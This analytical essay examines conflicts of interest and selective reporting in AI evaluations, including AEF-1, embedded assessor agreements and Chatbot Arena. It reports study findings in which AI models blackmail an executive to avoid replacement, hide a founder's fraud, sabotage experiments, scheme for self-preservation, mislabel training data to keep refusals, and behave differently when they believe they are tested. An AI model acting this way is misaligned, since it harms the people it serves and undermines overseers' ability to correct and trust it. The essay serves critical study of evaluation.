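Evaluators have tried to agree on common rules for such ties. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. The standard includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

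Several of its conditions concern conflicts of interest:

- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
- The checklist asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

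After Bak-Coleman criticised the forum members' ties to the AI industry in November 2026, people involved in the forum pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. In December he published a response arguing that the standard was full of loopholes.

His clearest objection is to the word "simultaneously". An evaluator can truthfully answer "no" even if they left a laboratory last month, have just finished consulting for one, or have a job offer from the company they are testing.

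Journals require authors to disclose older ties than AEF-1 does. The scientific journal *PNAS* covers competing interests from the 48 months before submission. On the standard disclosure form for medical journals, authors report most ties from the past 36 months, and support for the study itself from the start of planning, however long ago that was. Someone who left OpenAI in January 2025 and helped to evaluate its models in May 2026 would have to declare the job under either rule, but could answer "no" to AEF-1's question.

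Bak-Coleman gives two real examples involving OpenAI. One researcher consulted for the company on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI listed them as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. They later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the OpenAI job doesn't appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.

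Former employees are often best qualified to evaluate a company, because they know where to look. They may also still own its shares, or have left on bad terms. Banning them would do more harm than good, but requiring them to declare the job would add only one sentence to a paper. Journals generally take this approach and let authors with a declared tie publish.

### A job offer during an evaluation

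Bak-Coleman's most striking case is METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, because the evaluator didn't yet work for Anthropic. METR also seems to have told readers about the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures in the same report as his source.

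The case shows a flaw in the checklist more than dishonesty by METR. Someone who read only the checklist would have missed a tie that was in the full disclosures. A longer look-back period wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a prospective job lies in the future. The checklist needs a separate question about job offers and discussions.

METR's policy sets a broader test than AEF-1 does. Under it, staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders probably would if a staff member were negotiating for a job with the company under assessment.

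How much less readers should trust the report depends on what the evaluator did. The METR staff on the project amounted to about two and a half full-time people, so if the evaluator worked on it full time, they did around 40% of the work, and their judgement could have affected the whole report. The talks matter much less if the evaluator spent a few days checking data. Readers should therefore find out what the evaluator's role was and whether colleagues without the tie checked the work.

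### Stakes held by competitors

AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling the evaluator that tests its models, but Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitor from controlling that evaluator. OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI held.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company under an agreement. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman accepts that the companies didn't say in their announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investor with a small share usually has very little.

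The investment came 19 months before the assessment agreement, so it would fall within both a 36-month and a 48-month disclosure period even if Anthropic had since sold its shares. Transluce's policy also covers this kind of tie, because Transluce promises to disclose funding from both a system's developer and the developer's immediate competitors when it publishes findings about that system.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. They count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. A member with such a tie can take part in the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could do something similar by letting a person with a tie explain how a company's systems work while other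 people score the results.

Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 covers family members' shares only if they are held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant. It would not cover a brother, parent or close friend with a large holding of Anthropic shares. Journals struggle with friendships too, and no form can list every relationship that might influence someone. METR's reasonable-outsider test is more useful here than a longer checklist, if staff answer it honestly.

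### The funder's own holdings

Donors to evaluators may own stakes in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets those stakes go undisclosed. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving and was an early investor in Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Doing so removes much of the donors' personal profit. But a charity that holds shares in an AI company has more to give away when the company does well, and the evaluators it supports may benefit. The evaluators therefore still have an interest in the company, though a weaker and less direct one.

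An interest this remote is unlikely to change how an evaluator scores a particular test. It is more likely to affect which organisations get funding, much as a company's grants can make a method more common in a field without changing any researcher's mind. It should therefore count for less than a job offer or a fee when judging a single finding.

It also makes sense to trace ties no further than the funder's own investments, because almost everyone who can test advanced AI has some connection to the industry through a former colleague, a donor's donor or a pension fund. A tie that every evaluator shares may bias all their results, but it gives a reader no reason to trust one evaluator over another.

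## Work out which result would have paid

When a publisher has a tie to an AI company, the likely direction of any bias in its published number depends on which result would earn the publisher more. Suppose a security company and a developer each report that attackers can hijack a model in 30% of attempts. The security company earns more when the figure is high, so the true rate may be below 30%. The developer earns more when it is low, so the true rate may be above 30%. A reader who corrects in the wrong direction ends up further from the truth than one who makes no correction. If the true rate is 20% and the reader adjusts 30% up to 40%, the error doubles from 10 percentage points to 20.

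A reader can find the direction of the incentive by asking whether the publisher would have gained or lost from the opposite result, and whether it would have kept that result quiet. If it would have kept it quiet, its published results will lean towards the kind it prefers.

Knowing who paid isn't always enough to work out which result would have been profitable. Some life insurers, for example, paid for private letter ratings and still gained from generous ones.

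### Sellers of protection, data and advice

A security vendor that tests a new model such as DeepSeek's gains if the model looks easy to attack, because the vendor sells protection. If it also tests the model with its own product switched on, it gains if few of those attacks succeed. If it reports that attacks succeed 60% of the time without the product and 5% of the time with it, the first number may be too high and the second too low, so the advertised 55-point improvement may include both errors. It would be more surprising for the vendor to report that a free safeguard works just as well as its product.

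Data vendors gain from benchmarks that models fail, because failure creates demand for training data and new test questions. FrontierMath is a close example, although its maker, Epoch AI, is a research institute rather than a data vendor. The best earlier models had scored only 2%, and a test they already passed would have been worth much less to Epoch AI and its sponsor, OpenAI. OpenAI also wanted its new model, o3, to do well, so its ideal benchmark was one that only o3 passed. The 2% was probably accurate, since the problems were very hard. Commercial interest influenced the test's difficulty more than its marking.

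Consultancies gain the most from finding a problem that is serious enough to need advice but not serious enough to make the client abandon AI. A consultancy might survey 500 companies, report that 70% are "not ready" for AI agents, and describe its readiness service on the next page. It would have decided what counts as ready, and a less demanding definition might have given 30%. The incentive changes when the client is an AI developer. Anthropic has said it will pay Accenture for evaluations, and Accenture has less to gain from alarming results about Anthropic's models than about its other clients' preparations.

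### A rival's failures

Developers gain when competitors' models fail. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers into simulated jobs and looked for serious misbehaviour. Two of the five researchers work for Anthropic, and Lynch did the work on an Anthropic fellowship. Anthropic sells its Claude models for similar jobs.

In one scenario, an agent works on the laptop of a startup founder who is hiding from investors that he paid himself $35,000. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence in all 20 of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one. In another scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment it has to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and no Claude model did. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 runs, but it told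 the team.

Anthropic benefits from these comparisons, so readers have reason to suspect that they exaggerate the difference between Claude and its rivals. In the fraud scenario, though, the difference is probably real. The 95% intervals for how often each model altered records are roughly 84% to 100% for DeepSeek V4 and 1% to 24% for Opus 4.8. The researchers had refined the scenario mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and an OpenAI model, which would tend to raise those models' rates and not DeepSeek's, yet Opus 4.5 altered records in only two runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the scoring, and the transcripts are public. A rival model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also did well and never altered the records.

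The sabotage result is a weaker basis for comparison because the researchers refined that scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. Lynch and colleagues warn against using either result to rank models.

### The blackmail experiment

The direction of the commercial incentive is harder to work out when a laboratory publishes alarming findings about its own models. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 reported that the model had resorted to blackmail in a test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published later that year, extended the test to 16 models from several developers.

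Each model played an email assistant at an invented company and could send messages without approval. It learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers tried to rule out gentler options. For instance, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and nobody more senior was available. The researchers never told the models to blackmail anyone.

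The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. They ran each model 100 times in each version. No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a goal conflict.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail rate with threat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% |
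| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 0% |

The comparison is probably unfair to Claude. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they didn't look for scenarios in which other companies' models would do worse.

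Anthropic nevertheless gained something from the longer study. The system card had reflected badly only on Claude, whereas the study let Anthropic say that the behaviour wasn't specific to its own models. The results for rivals' models therefore served Anthropic's interest, even though the result for Opus 4 went against it. The rivals' results are still fairly convincing, because prompts designed to elicit the behaviour from Claude also elicited it from most of the other models, and Anthropic released the code so that anyone could repeat the test.

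### What later models did

In 2026 Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on the test, meaning none resorted to blackmail. This result has direct commercial value to Anthropic because it describes the models the company now sells. It deserves more scrutiny than the 96% result, although it attracted less criticism.

Anthropic chose not to report full results for these scenarios in Haiku 4.5's system card, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model's outputs had often included remarks that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation. That caution is hard to reconcile with presenting the later score as evidence of good behaviour.

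When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first decide whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. A model that got better at recognising tests could therefore score well without becoming safer.

Anthropic also published less flattering details about the improvement. After training on similar artificial scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did. In one experiment, training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind each choice reduced it to 3%. Anthropic accepts that its methods still can't rule out catastrophic behaviour.

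### Candour or publicity

A finding against interest is a result that harms its publisher, so the publisher is unlikely to report it unless it is what the research found. To qualify, the harm must be real and the publisher must have been free to stay silent. A company gives up very little by admitting a fault the day before a newspaper exposes it, or by describing the faults of a product it no longer sells.

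By this standard, the original disclosure looks costly. Anthropic published it when launching the model, as customers were deciding whether to buy, and no law required the company to run the test. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, praised Anthropic's transparency but reported a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. She also worried that other developers would disclose less to avoid a similar backlash. OpenAI had already released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025.

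Others saw the disclosure as publicity. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* cites Andrew Deck of the Nieman Journalism Lab, who reported that some critics called Anthropic's disclosures "spin". One of them, the Columbia classicist Joseph Howley, wrote that Anthropic was "getting exactly what it hoped for": breathless coverage of how clever and slightly dangerous its models were.

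David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called the study irresponsible, according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had rewritten the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result". The number is plausible, because the AI blogger Zvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Aengus Lynch, who led the study, as describing "iterating hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude. Zvi defends the work because its purpose was to find out whether such failures were possible at all.

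A third objection concerns regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opened a 2025 *New York Times* article with the blackmail test and went on to oppose a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that the rules he wanted would protect established companies from competition.

One of the study's harshest critics ended up supporting part of it. According to Zvi, a blogger called Nostalgebraist had dismissed the research as "deeply, offensively unserious", then rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but it still often schemed to preserve itself, and Nostalgebraist called this more alarming than Anthropic's own results. This finding also went against the blogger's interest because he had publicly committed to the opposite view, although no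 money was involved.

### Testing both explanations against what Anthropic did next

The blackmail study works better as an advertisement for a careful company than for Claude's power, because it showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper kind of model, misbehaved as often as Claude. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Fortune (2026) points out that many of the company's safety measures have also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses value. It adds that Amodei can be sincere and still market effectively.

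Finding a frightening fault and then announcing that it has been fixed makes a good sales story. Anthropic's later work on blackmail therefore can't show whether the company was motivated by safety or by its image, because either motive would have led it to fix the problem and say so.

The study by Lynch and colleagues provides a better test, because it also covers a fault that is dull and commercially awkward. Many companies use language models to grade the output of other models. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and told them that a truthful label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the researchers instead said that the wrong label would discourage refusals, it gave the wrong label in only 16.7%.

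GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. The researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so the comparison is unfair to Claude. Even so, a customer who needs a reliable judge could buy from a competitor because of these figures. The result also has little publicity value, since grading badly doesn't make a model look dangerously powerful. Publishing it is therefore stronger evidence of candour than publishing the blackmail study.

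Anthropic's record on regulation fits both explanations. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He also proposes requiring outside testing of every model above a certain level of computing power and letting the government block unsafe ones. These rules would apply to Anthropic too, and a blocked release could cost it a great deal.

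The rules could still favour large companies. If testing a model cost $20 million, that would be 4% of the funds of a challenger that had raised $500 million, but only 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year. Smaller developers would avoid the cost by staying below the threshold. Someone could support this proposal out of sincere fear of AI or a desire for fewer competitors, so it is weak evidence of why Anthropic published the blackmail study.

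Other evidence suggests that commercial pressure limits what Anthropic will give up for safety. The company has amended its core safety principle as competition has grown. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Amodei denies that the company engages in "safety theater". But in a February 2026 podcast quoted by Fortune, he said it was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

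Anthropic probably had both motives. The disclosure reduced trust in the company somewhat but also earned it a reputation for openness, so the finding deserves some of the extra credibility given to results that go against a company's interest, though less than a purely damaging result would. Even if Anthropic mainly wanted publicity, that is a poor reason to doubt that Opus 4 wrote the blackmail messages, since others can run the code. It is a better reason to doubt that the scenario was typical, because a company looking for attention would choose the most dramatic one. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

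### When the direction reverses

A company's interest can also change over the life of a product. Drug companies usually gain from trials that make their drugs look effective, but industry-sponsored animal studies of statins gave lower estimates of efficacy than studies without industry sponsorship. Krauth, Bero and colleagues reported this in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (2014), after examining 63 animal studies that tested whether statins reduced the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries.

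The drugs' average benefit was 0.73 standard deviations in industry-funded studies and 1.99 in studies with other funding. The margins of error, 0.47 to 1.00 and 1.31 to 2.68, don't overlap. Someone who assumed that industry money always inflates results would have lowered the industry figure, widening the gap between the two.

Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company's interests change between stages of testing. Before human trials, a company may benefit from underestimating how well a drug works, because it then wastes less money on trials of drugs that will never reach the market. During human trials, overestimating the drug helps to get it approved. Alternatively, the company may simply want an accurate answer at the first stage because it will pay for the later trials itself, whereas an academic may find a striking result easier to publish.

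This explanation is plausible but unproven. It fits less well for statins that doctors were already prescribing when the studies took place. The evidence is also thin, because only 19 of the 63 studies had any industry funding, and industry was the sole funder of only three. Another 15 didn't disclose their funding. Companies may also have run many animal studies they never published.

The written conclusions showed the opposite pattern to the measurements, favouring the statin in 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies (95%) and 21 of the 28 with other funding (75%). With so few studies, chance could just about explain that gap. Still, the same interest may shift a paper's numbers and its wording in different directions, so it is worth checking the results before relying on the summary.

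An AI developer is in a similar position when it tests whether an early model is ready to sell. A falsely reassuring result at that stage could lead to an expensive failure later. Once the model is on sale, the same developer has more reason to want reassuring results. The table therefore describes which results usually pay for each producer at the time of publication.

| Producer | Result that usually pays | Result that would be surprising |
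|---|---|---|
| Seller of protection | Models fail without its product and pass with it | A free safeguard works just as well |
| Data vendor | Models fail its benchmark, then improve with its data | Its data makes no difference |
| Consultancy | Clients have a problem that advice can solve | Clients need no help, or should abandon the project |
| Rival developer | Competitors' models do worse than its own | Its own model does worst |
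| Laboratory testing its own model | Low rates of misbehaviour, or a dramatic fault that it has fixed | A dull, unfixed fault in a model it is selling |

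## Find out what was tested but not published, and who could block it

A company can serve its commercial interests without changing any numbers, by leaving out unfavourable results. Readers should therefore ask how many models, versions, prompts and measures the researchers tried, how many they reported, and who had to approve publication.

A team that runs four versions of a model through five wordings of a test, and scores each run with three measures, has 60 figures to choose from. If its paper contains six of them, it matters how the team picked those six, and readers usually can't find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. In 2025, however, a group of researchers counted the hidden attempts on one of the most widely quoted rankings of AI models.

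### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests. They found that the operators had let some developers enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see the ratings and make public only the one they liked. To identify the variants, the researchers collected contests from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify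 their developer.

In a simulation, picking the best of 10 variants raised a developer's top score by about 100 points. In a test on the real site, two identical copies of one model got ratings 17 points apart by chance, and two different versions of another model got ratings 38 points apart.

The best-of-N rule from ratings shopping shows how much of such a gain could be luck. If all the variants are equally good, the best of 10 will score about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of a little over 6 points, so a developer with 27 equal variants would gain about 13 points on average. A 13-point lead corresponds to winning only about 52% of the votes, but it can decide the order when the leading models are close. A rival with an equally good model and a single attempt would outscore all 27 only one time in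 28.

But most of the simulated 100-point gain must come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. For the best of 10 to gain that much, the variants' scores would have to vary by about 65 points, which is ten times the random error from 3,000 votes.

LMArena, the group that ran the site, made roughly this point in its reply. It called the simulation flawed, arguing that the best of several different models really is better than the average one. It said that any developer could submit models for private testing, that those who submitted fewer weren't treated unfairly, and that it made no sense to list models the public couldn't use. It also argued that new votes after a model's release remove the effect of luck. The arithmetic supports that last argument. If the chosen variant had 3,000 private votes and collected 27,000 more in public, a 13-point gain would shrink to about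 1.3 points. But journalists tend to report a new model's ranking in its first few days, before most of those votes arrive.

LMArena's defence also assumes that the developer releases the variant that earned the score, and Meta hadn't done so. The votes that put Meta's model second on the leaderboard were genuine, but they were for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public couldn't download. The version people could download later came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy didn't match what it expected from developers, and it tightened its rules.

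Private testing also gave large developers more data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models that anyone can download received 29.7% between them. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That test used a fixed set of questions and a language model as judge, so it doesn't show how much the same training would affect human votes.

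Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena's leaderboard, so the company had something to gain from discrediting it. LMArena disputed some of the figures but didn't deny the private testing, which makes the central finding fairly reliable despite the conflict of interest.

Singh and colleagues recommended limiting private variants, for example to three per developer, and banning the withdrawal of scores. LMArena wouldn't publish scores for unreleased models but said it would change how it chose models for contests. Meanwhile the project, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, had become a company. It raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation in May 2025 and began selling evaluations later that year. By January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion, and it had shortened its name to Arena. Its founders promised that the leaderboard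 would never favour any provider, but the company now sells to developers it ranks, as Gray Swan does.

Before using an Arena score, readers should check that the name on the leaderboard exactly matches the released model's name, and wait until the model has many votes. Knowing how many variants the developer tested privately would also help, but readers still depend on the developer or Arena to disclose this.

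### Who approves publication inside a laboratory

Researchers who work for a developer need its permission to publish, and outsiders seldom hear about a refusal. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several members of staff before publishing. One insider said the company had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. Another said it had held back a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might look like an attack on a competitor.

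Google DeepMind replied that it was committed to advancing AI research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

Most of this comes from unnamed people, and outsiders can't count the papers that were never published. The six-month wait matters even if the rest is exaggerated, because a developer can replace a model in less time than that. A fault in a model customers no longer use doesn't count for much as a finding against interest.

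OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on harms such as job losses. OpenAI said the team did rigorous work and had expanded in scope since the company hired its first chief economist. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them.

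Kwon's position is reasonable for a company but awkward for readers of its research, because it gives managers a respectable reason to hold back a paper that describes a problem without offering a solution. But the dispute was about jobs rather than how models behave, and OpenAI does publish unflattering test results in its system cards, so there is no reason to assume that it withholds every bad result.

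Even partial filtering can mislead readers. If a laboratory's staff write ten reassuring papers and ten worrying ones, and managers approve all the reassuring papers but only four of the worrying ones, 71% of the published papers will be reassuring. A reader who knows managers can block papers should treat the absence of a worrying paper as only weak evidence that there was nothing to worry about.

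### What outside evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators used to have little time and limited access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The contracts signed in late 2026 allow much more, but each also gives the developer some control over what the public learns.

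Anthropic has the more open arrangement. It has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among these categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

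OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors in November 2026 and announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, but his *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that they fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

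| Agreement | What the evaluator can examine | What the company can keep from the public | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can | Material in the agreed categories | An unfavourable conclusion should get out, though perhaps without its evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with six staff for four months | Confidential evidence, and some of what employees say | The conclusions cover what Apollo saw, and it can list the questions it couldn't answer |
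| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Confidential information | A good result would apply to that training run only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Non-public information, and every result on models used only inside OpenAI | Silence about an unreleased model means nothing |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Confidential information | This is closer to joint research than to an audit, since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff |

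Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need either records that prove it or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

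This right is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing. But a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm three statements can't tell whether the missing material was a serious fault or a trade secret.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is the largest restriction in any of these agreements. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, and such models can be more capable than the ones on sale. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its supervisors and the released ones didn't, its public report could describe only the released ones. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see it. Transluce will also disclose which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

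Even without redactions, evaluators depend on what the company chooses to show them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels technically out of reach for now and place the best current practice at the lowest. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. But evaluators have little to gain from admitting that their current audits couldn't detect a company determined to cheat, so that part of the paper is easier to believe.

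### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work on Anthropic shows what difference these terms make in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk that its models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, noted that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

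Anthropic argued that the models probably weren't capable of doing much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if both of those claims were wrong. If one of the three arguments failed, readers would still be fairly safe as long as the other two were sound.

In October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but relied mainly on the first argument, that the models weren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous. They put less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk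 if there were one.

The headline "METR agrees that risk is low" would therefore be accurate, but it would not mean that METR approves of Anthropic's safety measures. METR's reason for agreeing also becomes weaker each time Anthropic trains a more capable model.

The METR researchers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and nothing in the text would have revealed the mistake. The missing antidepressant trials misled doctors in a similar way.

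METR did this review under older terms than the ones Anthropic announced that month. It worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Since Anthropic could have blocked the review, METR probably didn't include the criticisms to please the company. A wholly favourable review under the same terms would deserve more suspicion, because readers couldn't know whether Anthropic had blocked a less favourable one.

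In the spring, METR had reached a similar split verdict on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. Evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, had persuaded it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also criticised the survey for its small sample, in which one answer matters more.

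By November METR had far more access but could publish less of what it saw. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is believable, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can rely on its judgement but can't check it.

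Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR published the assessment only three weeks after that announcement, so it may not show how the narrower terms will work in practice.

One disclosed detail shows how a public summary can be more reassuring than the document behind it. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it had plausibly exceeded that figure. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have pictured a smaller number. In its companion *Review of the "Risks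 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Signs a reader can see

Most readers will never see an internal version, but selective reporting often leaves traces in the public one.

The easiest omission to find is a test that the developer used to report. It takes about ten minutes to compare a developer's last two system cards and list the tests missing from the newer one. The developer may have a good reason for dropping a test. For example, Anthropic's task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that its models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. A developer that retires a test for this reason can say so and publish the final score. A test that disappears without explanation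 just after a bad result is more worrying, as is one that the developer replaces with a new test that has no earlier scores for comparison.

Missing counts are another warning sign. "The model cheated in 5% of cases" could mean one run in 20 or 500 in 10,000, and without the number of runs a reader can't tell whether the researchers stopped at a convenient point. The number of prompts and settings they tried beforehand matters just as much, but papers mention it less often. Checking whether the reported counts add up to the total also sometimes reveals dropped or miscounted answers.

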